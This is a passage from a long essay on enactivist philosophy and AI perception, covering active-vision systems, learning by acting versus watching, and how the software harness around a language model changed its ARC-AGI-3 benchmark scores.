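Suppose a network has learned to output "cat" whenever a certain faint pattern is present. If an altered picture of a dog contains that pattern and the network labels it "cat", the network has in one sense made no mistake, though it is natural to say that it wrongly believes the picture shows a cat. The output is wrong only if it means what people mean by "cat", and that meaning comes from the people who labelled the training pictures. Adams and Aizawa would call this derived content, like the meaning of the words in Otto's notebook.

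A child can seem to be in a similar position. She may learn the word "cat" from the look of cats and then apply it to a convincing toy. We say that she falsely believes the toy is a cat, not that she correctly believes it is cat-shaped. We say this partly because her word "cat" is tied to cats by much more than their look. She expects the toy to move and drink milk, and she changes her mind when she picks it up and finds a battery compartment.

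A simple classifier has none of these connections. It outputs one of ten labels, and it does not use "cat" to infer anything about milk or to revise its label for the previous picture. On a very thin view of belief, any state that carries information and guides a response is a belief. On that view, the classifier inside a robot could believe that there is a cat on the carpet, since the label would make the robot steer round it. Most accounts also require a belief to combine with other beliefs and with goals, and to change when evidence goes against it.

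The faint patterns make the thin view less attractive because they leave it unclear what the belief would be about. The label "cat" could indicate an animal, a texture that usually goes with the animal, or an artifact of the network's own processing. These nearly always occur together in ordinary photographs, so we cannot work out from the network's successes which one the label indicates. They do not all occur together in the altered dog, but the robot that steers round it behaves the same way whichever one the label indicates.

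## Vision systems that choose what to look at

A person who cannot make out a distant object will walk closer, shade their eyes or put on glasses. The classifiers in the ObjectNet and CIFAR-10 experiments could not get a better view, because the researchers chose every picture. Engineers have since built systems that adjust the camera, enlarge part of the picture or move to another viewpoint. Enactivists would expect these abilities to make a deep difference, because they regard seeing as something an agent does.

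### Seeing as a skill

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë gave the best-known version of this idea in 2001. They used the term *sensorimotor contingencies* for the lawful ways sensory input changes with movement. When the eyes turn left, everything in view shifts right. When a person steps forward, the things ahead look larger. Closing the eyes blanks out vision but does not affect hearing. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) explains that, on this view, perceiving means mastering such patterns and using them to explore.

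O'Regan and Noë took change blindness as evidence that people store little visual detail and look again when they need it, much as Pengi does with its board. People often miss a large change in a photograph, such as an engine vanishing from an aeroplane, if the screen goes blank for a moment between the two versions. If the brain kept a complete picture of the scene, one might expect the viewer to spot the difference. But this evidence is weaker than it first seems, because a viewer might store both versions in detail and fail to compare them.

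Engineers arrived at a similar idea for practical reasons. In 1988 the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy argued that a machine needs a strategy for controlling its sensors, since people look as well as see. The computer scientist Dana Ballard argued in 1991 that controlling the gaze can also make a hard calculation easy. Suppose a camera moves sideways at speed *v* while turning to keep a point at distance *F* in the centre of its view. An object at distance *Z*, roughly in line with that point, drifts across the image at an angular speed of

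*v*(1/*Z* − 1/*F*)

If a camera moves sideways at 0.1 metres per second while staying aimed at a point 2 metres away, an object 1 metre away drifts across the image at 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 radians per second, or about 3 degrees per second, in the direction opposite to the camera's movement. An object 4 metres away drifts half as fast, in the same direction as the camera. The direction of drift therefore shows whether an object is nearer or farther than the point, even if the camera's speed is unknown.

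Anyone who later watched a film from this camera would see the same drift. Ballard's example is a good reason to control a camera well, but it doesn't establish whether the viewer has to control it.

### Two kittens with the same view

Richard Held and Alan Hein designed an experiment in 1963 to separate seeing visual motion from producing it by moving. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a round enclosure with striped walls. One kitten in each pair wore a harness and walked about. The other sat in a small gondola at the opposite end of a pivoting bar, and gears and chains copied the first kitten's movements to the gondola. Both kittens therefore saw nearly the same moving stripes, but only one produced the movement by walking.

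Held and Hein then tested how the kittens used their eyes. The kittens that had walked stretched out their paws when lowered towards a table, blinked at an approaching object and avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The carried kittens failed these tests but passed after two days of moving freely in a lit room, so the gondola had probably not damaged their eyes.

Held and Hein gave both groups of kittens nearly the same views, whereas comparing kittens that walk in the light with kittens that stay in the dark would have changed both what the animals saw and what they did. The difference in skill must therefore come from something else about walking, but not necessarily from control over the view. The carried kittens may have been bored. The psychologist Richard Walk and his colleagues later reported that kittens that could not walk about learned to avoid a drop if they had interesting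 moving toys to watch. The tests also all involved movement. A kitten that has never used its eyes to guide its paws might still tell a circle from a diamond, but Held and Hein did not test this.

### Cameras that adjust to the network

The simplest way for a machine to control its view is to change the camera's settings. To study this, Baek, Park and colleagues built the ImageNet-ES dataset, described in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). They showed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one many times, with the ceiling lamps on and off. They photographed each test picture with 27 combinations of light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, and took five more shots with automatic exposure.

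A year later, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lens, a method that chooses among such settings without changing the network.

1. The camera photographs the scene with each of the available settings.
2. The network labels every photograph and gives each possible label a probability.
3. The software records the highest of these probabilities as the network's confidence in that photograph.
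4. The software keeps the photograph with the highest confidence and takes its label as the answer.

They made a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, from printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 networks.

| Camera setting | Pictures on a screen | Printed pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
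| Best single setting for everything | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and network | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beats automatic exposure by about 26 points on both datasets. On the screen pictures, a network with 12 million weights scored 83.5% with Lens, while one with 632 million scored 79.0% with automatic exposure. The best single camera setting is a more informative comparison, because it shows what a network can do when nobody adjusts the camera to each scene. Lens beats that setting by 12 points on the screen pictures but by only 1.5 points on the printed ones. On the printed pictures, one sensible fixed setting could therefore have produced nearly all of the gain over automatic exposure, although Baek and colleagues picked theirs with hindsight.

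Automatic exposure did worse than a random setting on the screen pictures. Baek and colleagues attribute this to camera makers designing it for human eyes, and some of the photographs that Lens chose do look far too dark or too bright to a person. Something about these particular rooms may also have led the camera to a bad exposure.

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, investigated this by rephotographing 20 of the printed pictures with the same 27 settings while varying the print size and camera zoom. They also photographed four scale models (a dog, a frog and two cars) under three kinds of lighting.

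| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original dataset, same 20 pictures | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| Scale models | 62.5% | 51.4% |

Lens loses its lead in every new set-up. The choice of 20 pictures can't explain this, because Lens leads by about 20 points on the original photographs of the same pictures. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the original camera may have set its exposure for a large white page and left the small picture on it too dark. But their own small prints also sat on white pages, and automatic exposure still worked. They could not identify the cause. The test with scale models used only 12 scenes, made from four objects under three lights.

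Better control may still bring large gains. With the best setting for each scale model and network, accuracy reached 97.9%. But this figure overstates how well the camera can do, because it counts a success if any of 288 photographs gets a correct label. The networks chose from 1,000 labels, 118 of them dog breeds, so even a network that guessed at random for each photograph would almost certainly name a dog breed at least once.

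### Zooming into a picture

Many recent models that handle both images and text can zoom in on part of an image while answering a question. The model receives the whole image, writes some reasoning, and may then give the coordinates of a rectangle. Software cuts out the rectangle, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input. The model then continues, and may zoom in again before it answers.

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two such models by rewarding correct answers. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL, which had not been taught to zoom, averaged 48.4% on six tests without the zoom tool and 42.2% with it. Qwen3-VL, already trained to zoom by its makers, scored 53.0% without the tool and 61.2% with it.

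To find out what the training improved, Ma and colleagues tested each model both ways throughout and used a simple identity:

change in score with the tool = change in score without it + change in the tool's advantage

Most of the change was in the score without the tool, which rose to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank. Models trained the same way but without the zoom tool reached 64.4% and 67.8%, so they became better at answering from a single view without needing to practice zooming.

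The models were often poor at deciding where to look. Ma and colleagues examined 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after zooming. It had cropped the wrong place in 52 and the right place in 37, and in the other 10 the object remained hard to make out.

In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to the kitten experiment by choosing which region to show the model. They first shrank each image to about a seventeenth of its pixels. On V\*, a test about small details in large photographs, three models scored between 48% and 59% from the shrunken image. With an enlarged crop of the right region from the original, they scored between 91% and 95%. The models therefore did not need to choose where to look to achieve this improvement.

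A crop from the original image contains detail that the shrunken image has lost. To test whether this detail explains the improvement, Ge and colleagues enlarged the same region of the shrunken image, which adds no information. Across their tests, this fixed between 47% and 73% of the mistakes that the sharper crop had fixed. Enlarging a random region of the same size fixed only 1% to 3%.

Enlarging helps because these models divide an image into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers. An image 448 pixels wide and high might become 256 squares, with a purple umbrella taking up nine of them. If the software enlarges the umbrella to about five times its width and height, it fills all 256 squares, and the model has far more numbers to represent it.

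In these cases, zooming only lets the model process data it already had in a more useful form, whereas a person who walks closer to an object receives new light from it. Because the environment contributes nothing new, the improvement is not evidence that perception needs continuing contact with the world. Correcting some of the other mistakes does require new detail, particularly when the question is about small print.

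A model still needs to be able to find the right region when nobody points it out. When Ge and colleagues asked the models to mark the region on the shrunken images, the models' boxes covered the target in only 19% to 62% of questions.

### Moving to a better viewpoint

A camera facing the side of a tall box has to move to show what is inside, because changing its settings or cropping the image won't help. *Toward Ambulatory Vision* (2025) describes a system for such cases that takes one view and a question, and predicts how the camera should move to get a more informative view. A separate model then answers the question from the new view. The movement predictor learned from pairs of computer-generated views, one poor and one good, and the paper reports that it also works in real scenes.

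Another part of the system moves the camera, so the model that answers is like the kitten carried in the gondola. If it answers well, then answering the question requires a good view, but the model doesn't have to choose that view itself.

*Rendering-Free Lookahead for Question-Guided Active Vision* (2026) adds a way to judge a movement before making it. During training, the system generates the views that various movements would produce, and a model that handles pictures and text estimates whether each view would be enough to answer the question. A second network learns to predict these estimates from the question, the recent views and a proposed movement. After training, the system chooses the movement with the highest predicted estimate, without generating any future views. In 377 tests in unfamiliar surroundings, its average score was 43% higher than that of a system in which the picture-and-text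 model chose movements directly.

Both systems move, so the 43% measures the benefit of choosing movements well rather than of moving at all. It is a relative gain, so a rise from 30 to 43 would count as 43%.

This system comes closer than Lens to what O'Regan and Noë described. Lens tries every setting and keeps the best result, so it needs no knowledge of how a change of setting will alter the picture. The moving system has learned something about how raising the camera would change its view, though only as a prediction of how useful the new view would be.

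### A skill of the loop, or a better picture?

If an engineer saved the photograph that Lens selected and gave it to a copy of the network that had no part in selecting it, the copy would output the same label, because it has the same weights and receives the same input. The kitten experiment, repeated with such a network, would therefore find no difference between the copy that took part in choosing the picture and the copy that didn't. Any improvement in accuracy from Lens comes from the better picture it supplies.

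Beer's agent tells circles from diamonds by moving back and forth while the object falls. Giving a copy of the network the saved input from any single moment would not be enough to get the right answer, whereas a saved photograph is enough for Lens. In this sense the agent's skill, unlike recognition in Lens, depends on a continuing loop of sensing and moving.

A vision system in a dim room has to get a good photograph as well as recognize what is in it. The ability to get one belongs to the whole system, which includes the camera, the software that compares confidence, and the network whose probabilities that software uses. Baek and colleagues also found that the settings that suit one network can be bad for another, so a picture is better only for a particular network. Someone who locates intelligence in the network can accept all of this and say that the system combines a skilled network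 with a simple method for choosing its input. That description fits Lens well, but it fits the system that predicts useful movements less well, because choosing where to look also takes skill, even though that skill is itself in a network.

### Can recorded video teach the same things?

In all of these comparisons, the recogniser had finished learning, whereas the kittens were still learning. An agent may need to act in order to *acquire* certain skills, even if it can later use them on pictures someone else has chosen.

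In his contribution to the white paper *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), the computer scientist Yilun Du argues that a robot can discover things by moving and intervening that are hard to infer from watching. It can look behind an obstacle, or push, lift or open an object to find out how stable the object is and how its parts move. It can also test its predictions and look for situations where they fail. Du cites Held and Hein's experiment with kittens in support, but that experiment shows at most that acting matters for learning to guide one's own movements.

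Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind argues in the same white paper that large models trained to generate video are the way to general visual intelligence. A classifier can do well by labeling an image "cow" whenever it detects grass, but a model that generates a video of a cow has to get the cow, the grass, the light and the shadows right. He notes that Google's Veo 3 can outline objects and solve some mazes, although nobody trained it specifically for these tasks. Zhuang Liu of Princeton adds that with enough computing power and varied visual experience, models may even learn where to look without being designed to do so. He thinks some forms of visual intelligence may take 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much computing and data processing as language models need.

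Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu argue that a convincing video of a falling cup shows that a model has learned what falling cups look like, but not that it represents mass or friction. They leave open whether models will eventually learn such properties by predicting pixels. Rafiee and Sutton give the example of a system that has learned from video that traffic lights go from green to yellow to red. It can predict the next colour, but it may not have learned what to do when the light breaks.

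This example is less decisive than it seems, because people also film broken traffic lights and the drivers and engineers who deal with them. Video records other people's actions, so a network that watches thousands of people lift boxes can learn how heavy boxes behave without lifting any. But the recordings are a biased sample. People usually push doors that open by pushing, so few recordings show someone pushing a door that must be pulled. An agent that can act can push such a door and see what happens.

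Georg Ostrovski and Will Dabney of DeepMind and Pablo Samuel Castro of Google Research found a similar problem in networks in 2021, using an experiment much like the one with kittens. One network learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. A second, passive network, with the same design but different starting weights, learned from a recording of the first network's games. The passive network usually played much worse. The active network tried the moves it overrated and learned from the results, but the recording often contained no examples of the moves the passive network overrated, so nothing corrected those mistakes. Much of the difference disappeared when the passive network got 10% to 20% of its training data from its own play.

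This supports Du for skills that consist of choosing actions. It does not show that a network must act to learn what things look like or how they usually move, and the results from video models suggest that it can learn much of this by watching. The two kinds of learning can be combined. In 2025, Meta's researchers trained a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that included the arms' movements. The model could then plan how to pick up and move objects with arms in laboratories it had no data from. People controlled the arms in those 62 hours of recordings, so the model learned the effects of movements it had not chosen.

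## One language model run inside different software: ARC-AGI-3

An agent that learns by acting must remember what its actions revealed. A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so what it found out earlier can affect its next move only if that information is included in its input. The harness, the software that feeds the model this input, determines what is included. In September 2026, the same model scored 62.7% on a set of puzzles in one harness and 99.9% in another.

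### Puzzles without instructions

The puzzles belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each environment as a small turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

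Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine the rules the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would have to rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

Pengi could read everything it needed off its board. In ARC-AGI-3, the current grid doesn't show what a key does, or that a certain move failed ten turns ago, so a player has to remember these things or find them out again. Finding them out again lowers the score, which depends on how many actions the player takes. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Before the launch, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and it compares an AI's action count on each level with the median count of the people who completed that level. In March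 2026, people could solve every environment, but every leading AI model scored below 1%.

### What the harness does between moves

To make a single move, the model and its harness go through roughly these steps:

1. The harness writes the current grid as text.
2. It sends the model this text, along with whatever it has kept from earlier turns.
3. The model produces some private reasoning and then a reply that names an action.
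4. The harness checks the reply for a valid action. A click, for example, needs two whole numbers between 0 and 63. If a reply in the structured format is invalid, the harness tries again, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*.
5. The harness passes the action to the game, which returns the next grid.
6. It stores part of the exchange for later turns and drops the rest.

The last step caused an argument in July 2026. ARC Prize had scored GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, at 7.8%, and OpenAI's engineers investigated the low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol's input still included its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness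 also dropped the oldest messages. If each cell takes one character, a grid takes 4,096, so the record could hold at most 42 grids.

OpenAI changed both settings. With *retained reasoning*, the model's earlier reasoning stays in its input. With *compaction*, a summary replaces the older part of a long record. On the 25 games that anyone can play online, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published no score for either change alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

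Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set the record with 30.2% in the official harness, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this score with Sol's 38.3%. The comparison is poor because only Sol had the new settings, and its score came from the public games. Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps off the web and uses for its official results. But the original comparison may have been unfair too, because ARC Prize may have reached OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

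Chollet answered that a harness must not be custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He did not object to general settings available to every customer. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In early September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published the model's scores from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that the model's maker designed for it. For Astra, this meant compaction and retained reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read. Both harnesses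 used the same games, available moves and scoring.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
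| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figure of 62.7% comes from max effort and the 99.9% from high effort. Changing the harness changes the score by about 54 points on average. In an analysis of variance on these 12 scores, the harness accounts for 85% of the variation, reasoning effort for 8% and their interaction for 7%. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so the interaction share also includes chance, and the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may not mean much. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gaps between harnesses, which range from 36 to 80 points and are all in the same direction.

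Effort seems to matter much more in the Standard harness than in the other. Going from low to max adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the other, where the low-effort score was already 2 points from the maximum.

The harness with the better score also cost less to run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. When both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and took less than a third of the time. This fits OpenAI's explanation that a model without access to its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again at every move.

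Astra's notes were fairly good. It invented a compact shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. An entry like this has the same role for Astra as a line in Otto's notebook has for him. But the notes evidently did not make up for losing the reasoning behind them.

ARC Prize calls the Standard score "a consistent, apples-to-apples comparison across providers". OpenAI used the other score when it announced Astra. According to Fortune (2026), a draft of the announcement gave the score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at max effort, and the published version gave 99.99%.

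The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that OpenAI had declared the era of artificial general intelligence based on this score, and objected that what scored 99.9% "is an assembled system, and the thing on sale is a model". It also pointed out that news stories, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although these scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The change of model therefore accounts for about 55 of the 92 points of apparent gain, at least if one changes the model before the harness. Calculating its share in the other order would require Sol's score on the semi-private games in the Provider Adapter.

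ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. But its president, Greg Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes in its announcement, said Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark because it took fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. That figure comes from the Provider Adapter, so ARC Prize compared Astra with people using the harness it doesn't use to compare companies.

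### Later scores and other harnesses

ARC Prize's *Results* shows that other models caught up quickly. By 20 November 2026 it listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models scored far lower, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

This list has one column for ARC-AGI-3 and does not show which harness produced each score. GPT-6's 99.95% must come from the Provider Adapter, since no Standard run came near it. GPT-5.6 is listed with its old 7.78%, so anyone reading down the column will make the comparison that The Next Web warned against. The list also does not show whether Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 would do as well in the Standard harness, or whether they gain as much from their makers' settings as Astra does.

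Some companies have built far more elaborate harnesses. The software company Agno reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent powered by GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels. On Agno's scoreboard, Sol reached 96.15% in a run labelled "cold", before "warm" runs that got up to 100%. So the same model has scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 96.15% on the public games. The Next Web mentions an Nvidia harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. These companies have products to promote, and developers can adapt their software to the public games, a practice Chollet's rule is meant to prevent.

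More software does not always help. ARC Prize (2026) noted that one of the first winning entries in a competition on the benchmark got its best score with all its extra components turned off.

### A study in which the harness hardly mattered

A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of language models doing scientific work. Each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) was run in each of two harnesses, across eight scientific domains. In one domain the model had to run molecular simulations, in another it had to identify metal ions in a solution by adding simulated chemicals, and in a third it had to work out a hidden resistor network from measurements.

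In one harness, called ReAct, the model wrote its reasoning and its requests to use tools in a single stream of text. In the other, it made these requests in a structured format that the software could read directly. Everything else was the same.

Ríos-García and colleagues then measured how much each factor contributed, in two stages. They gave every model a quiz for each domain, with separate questions for knowledge and for reasoning, and estimated its abilities with the same kind of formula that Epoch AI uses for its index. They then used these abilities to predict *p*, the probability that a run succeeds. In simplified form, the equation is:

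log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *m* + *k*·*K* + *r*·*R* + *s* + *v* + *c*

*K* and *R* are the model's knowledge and reasoning abilities in that domain. The terms *s*, *v* and *c* adjust for the harness, the length of the tool descriptions and the scope of the problem, and *m* is a starting level. The weights *k* and *r* can differ between environments and scopes, so good reasoning may matter more in identifying ions than in running a simulation.

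Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the environment and its scope for 30.1%, the harness for 1.5%, and the tool descriptions for 0.1%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the base model determines performance and that better harnesses won't fix its faults.

The 41.4% that the paper attributes to the base model includes some interaction between model and domain, because the paper measures reasoning ability separately for each model in each domain. A model that reasons well about circuits and badly about spectra therefore has two different values of *R*. The harness adjustment *s* also seems to be the same for every model. If so, a harness that helped one model and hurt another would add little to the 1.5%. The raw scores still support the general picture, since they differed more between models than between harnesses in nearly all the environments.

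Another, stronger kind of help was to start a run with steps copied from an earlier successful run. For routine work, such as building a program to predict the properties of materials, one or two copied steps raised the success rate. For identifying ions or working out the structure of a molecule, the models improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Evidently, a record of good reasoning doesn't help a model much if the model can't continue that reasoning.

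### When models change places

The average effects of the model and the harness can hide how the effect of one depends on the other. In 2025, Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents by model, harness and benchmark. Their initial study included 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench, requires an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Late that year, they added runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, to earlier runs in a harness called CORE-Agent.

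| CORE-Bench, % of tasks solved | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

The newer model scores 9 points lower than the older one in CORE-Agent and 36 points higher in Claude Code, so changing the software shifts the gap between them by 45 points. Nine points is only four of the 45 tasks, so the older model's lead in CORE-Agent may be luck, but the newer model's lead in Claude Code is too large for luck to explain. Someone who had tested both models only in CORE-Agent would have concluded that Anthropic had made no progress on this kind of work.

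### How the harness can account for 85% or 1.5%

The share of variance due to the harness depends on how much the tested harnesses differ. Suppose three models average 20%, 50% and 80%, and one harness adds a point to each model's score while another subtracts a point. The variance between models is then 600 and the variance between harnesses is 1, so the harness's share is less than 0.2%. If the harnesses instead add and subtract 15 points, the variance between them is 225 and the harness's share is 27%, although the models' averages are the same.

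The two harnesses in the science experiment were similar in this sense because both added the result of each action to a growing record that the model could see. They differed mainly in how the model expressed its requests, whereas ARC Prize's harnesses differed in what the model could remember. The 85% also comes from a table with only one model, so the choice of model could not explain any of the variation.

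The two groups also define the harness differently. Ríos-García and colleagues count tools as part of the environment, while ARC Prize counts them as part of the harness. ARC Prize tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. If tools count as part of the environment, a small share attributed to the harness doesn't show how much tools help.

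Scores near the maximum can also hide differences. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scores so high at every effort level that the benchmark can no longer measure what extra reasoning adds, and it will be similarly poor at distinguishing two models that both score 99%. The best combinations also scored near the maximum on the easiest scientific work. But no combination reached 60% on the hardest versions of the ion and molecule problems, so high scores can't explain why the harness made little difference there.

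A harness may also matter more to a model that was trained with it. OpenAI says it trains its models to reason privately before acting, with the reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. If so, the Standard harness removes something the model has learned to rely on, while a model trained to keep careful notes might lose much less. The same could be true of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and OpenAI has an interest in it. A proper test would be to train copies of one model with and without retained reasoning and run both in each harness.

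### What scored 99.9%?

There is a good case that 99.9% is Astra's real score and that the Standard harness merely prevented the model from showing its ability. The adapter contains no information about the games. It does not make every model good at them either, since Sol with much the same settings got 38.3% on the public games, so the rest of Astra's success must come largely from its weights. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their thinking from one move to the next, and they would probably have needed more moves if they had kept only a few notes of it.

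On this reading, a company should report how its model performs with the memory that customers will get, and treat the Standard score as its performance under a handicap. But there is no obvious point at which support stops being proper. If memory is allowed, someone will ask for a scratch pad, and then for a code interpreter. ARC Prize bases its limit on what human testers had. They had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize describes the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That limit works for comparing Astra with people, but it does not help with comparing Astra with Claude.

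The Next Web attributes the 99.9% to a larger system, but the 62.7% also belongs to one, because software in the Standard harness still stores the notes, converts the grid into text and turns replies into moves. Without that software, the network could not make a move. The comparison is therefore between two systems that share a network. It is also not so clear that only a model is on sale, because any developer can use the features in the adapter, as The Next Web itself says. Whether this sort of memory counts as part of an intelligent system depends on the criterion, and Barack and Jaegle's criterion would exclude anything that Astra needs for every task.

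Someone who takes this view should always describe the harness when reporting a score. This would also help people who credit the skill to the network. A company that builds a product on Astra but discards the model's reasoning between requests should not expect the performance OpenAI announced.

The rules for winning and scoring are the same in both harnesses, so it seems more accurate to say that the system changed than that the task did. One could still argue that the tasks differ, and ARC Prize comes close to this when it says that the two harnesses can be used to answer different questions. In the Standard harness, a player has to decide what to write down as well as how to win, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to do both.

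The description fits some of the other harnesses better. Agno gave Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about the games, and Gemini scored 96.42%. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure how efficiently a player learns a game on first contact, and a score obtained with a manual doesn't measure that. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, is a clearer example. The Decoder reports that in a hand-built harness it scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the 97.1% came from the people who had studied the game, as Agre and Chapman had studied theirs.

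Rebecca Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, goes further and argues that benchmarks help to constitute what they measure. The July dispute gives this some support, since a decision about which text to delete made Sol look nearly incapable of learning a simple game. But Sol does worse when the harness discards its reasoning than when the harness keeps it, and that was true before anyone ran the test. If the task has changed, though, the scores should not be ranked together, just as nobody would rank open-book exam scores against closed-book ones.

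## Language models tested against the enactive view

The people at OpenAI and ARC Prize cared how GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but most enactivists would say that Astra itself could not care, because it would have gone on existing just as before if it had lost every game. They argue, starting from single cells, that a mind needs something to lose, and a better harness would not provide that.

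### From a living cell to sense-making

In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that *autopoiesis*, or self-production, sets living things apart. Unlike a car factory, a cell mostly makes itself. Chemical reactions inside the cell make its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

In simplified form, the argument from there to sense-making runs as follows:

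1. A cell produces and maintains itself.
2. It is *precarious*, because its parts keep breaking down and it will fall apart unless it keeps replacing them.
3. Some things in its surroundings therefore help it to go on existing, and others harm it. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else wants from it.
4. The cell is also *adaptive*, which means that it registers whether its situation is getting better or worse and changes its behaviour accordingly.
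5. So the cell has standards of its own and deals with its surroundings in the light of them. This is sense-making.

Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity to autopoiesis, or self-production, in 2005, because self-production alone is all or nothing. Suppose a bacterium dies when its energy reserve falls below 10 units. At 12 units, it is producing itself just as much as it was at 30, so by the standard of autopoiesis alone it is no worse off. An adaptive bacterium responds to the fall before the reserve reaches 10. If the sugar around it is increasing, it keeps swimming in the same direction for longer, and if not, it turns sooner.

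Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such additions as extensions of the original theory, or "perhaps even departures" from it. Many enactivists now attribute *autonomy* to any network of precarious processes that keep one another going, whether or not the processes are chemical. Habits may form such a network. Someone who runs every morning stays fit enough to enjoy running, and the enjoyment keeps her running, but the habit fades if she stops. This version of the view does not reduce all of a person's standards to survival, and it leaves open whether something that isn't made of cells could have standards.

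The step from self-maintenance to standards is the most doubtful. Barrett asks whether it brings real purposes back into biology or only explains more cleverly why living things seem to have them. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* bacteria swim towards some chemicals they cannot use as food. Two descriptions fit everything the bacterium does. An enactivist can say that it is making a mistake, which only a being with standards can do. A sceptic can reply that the bacterium responds to whatever fits its receptors, that natural selection explains the receptors, and that calling sugar "good" adds nothing to the explanation.

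### Why action and feedback are not enough

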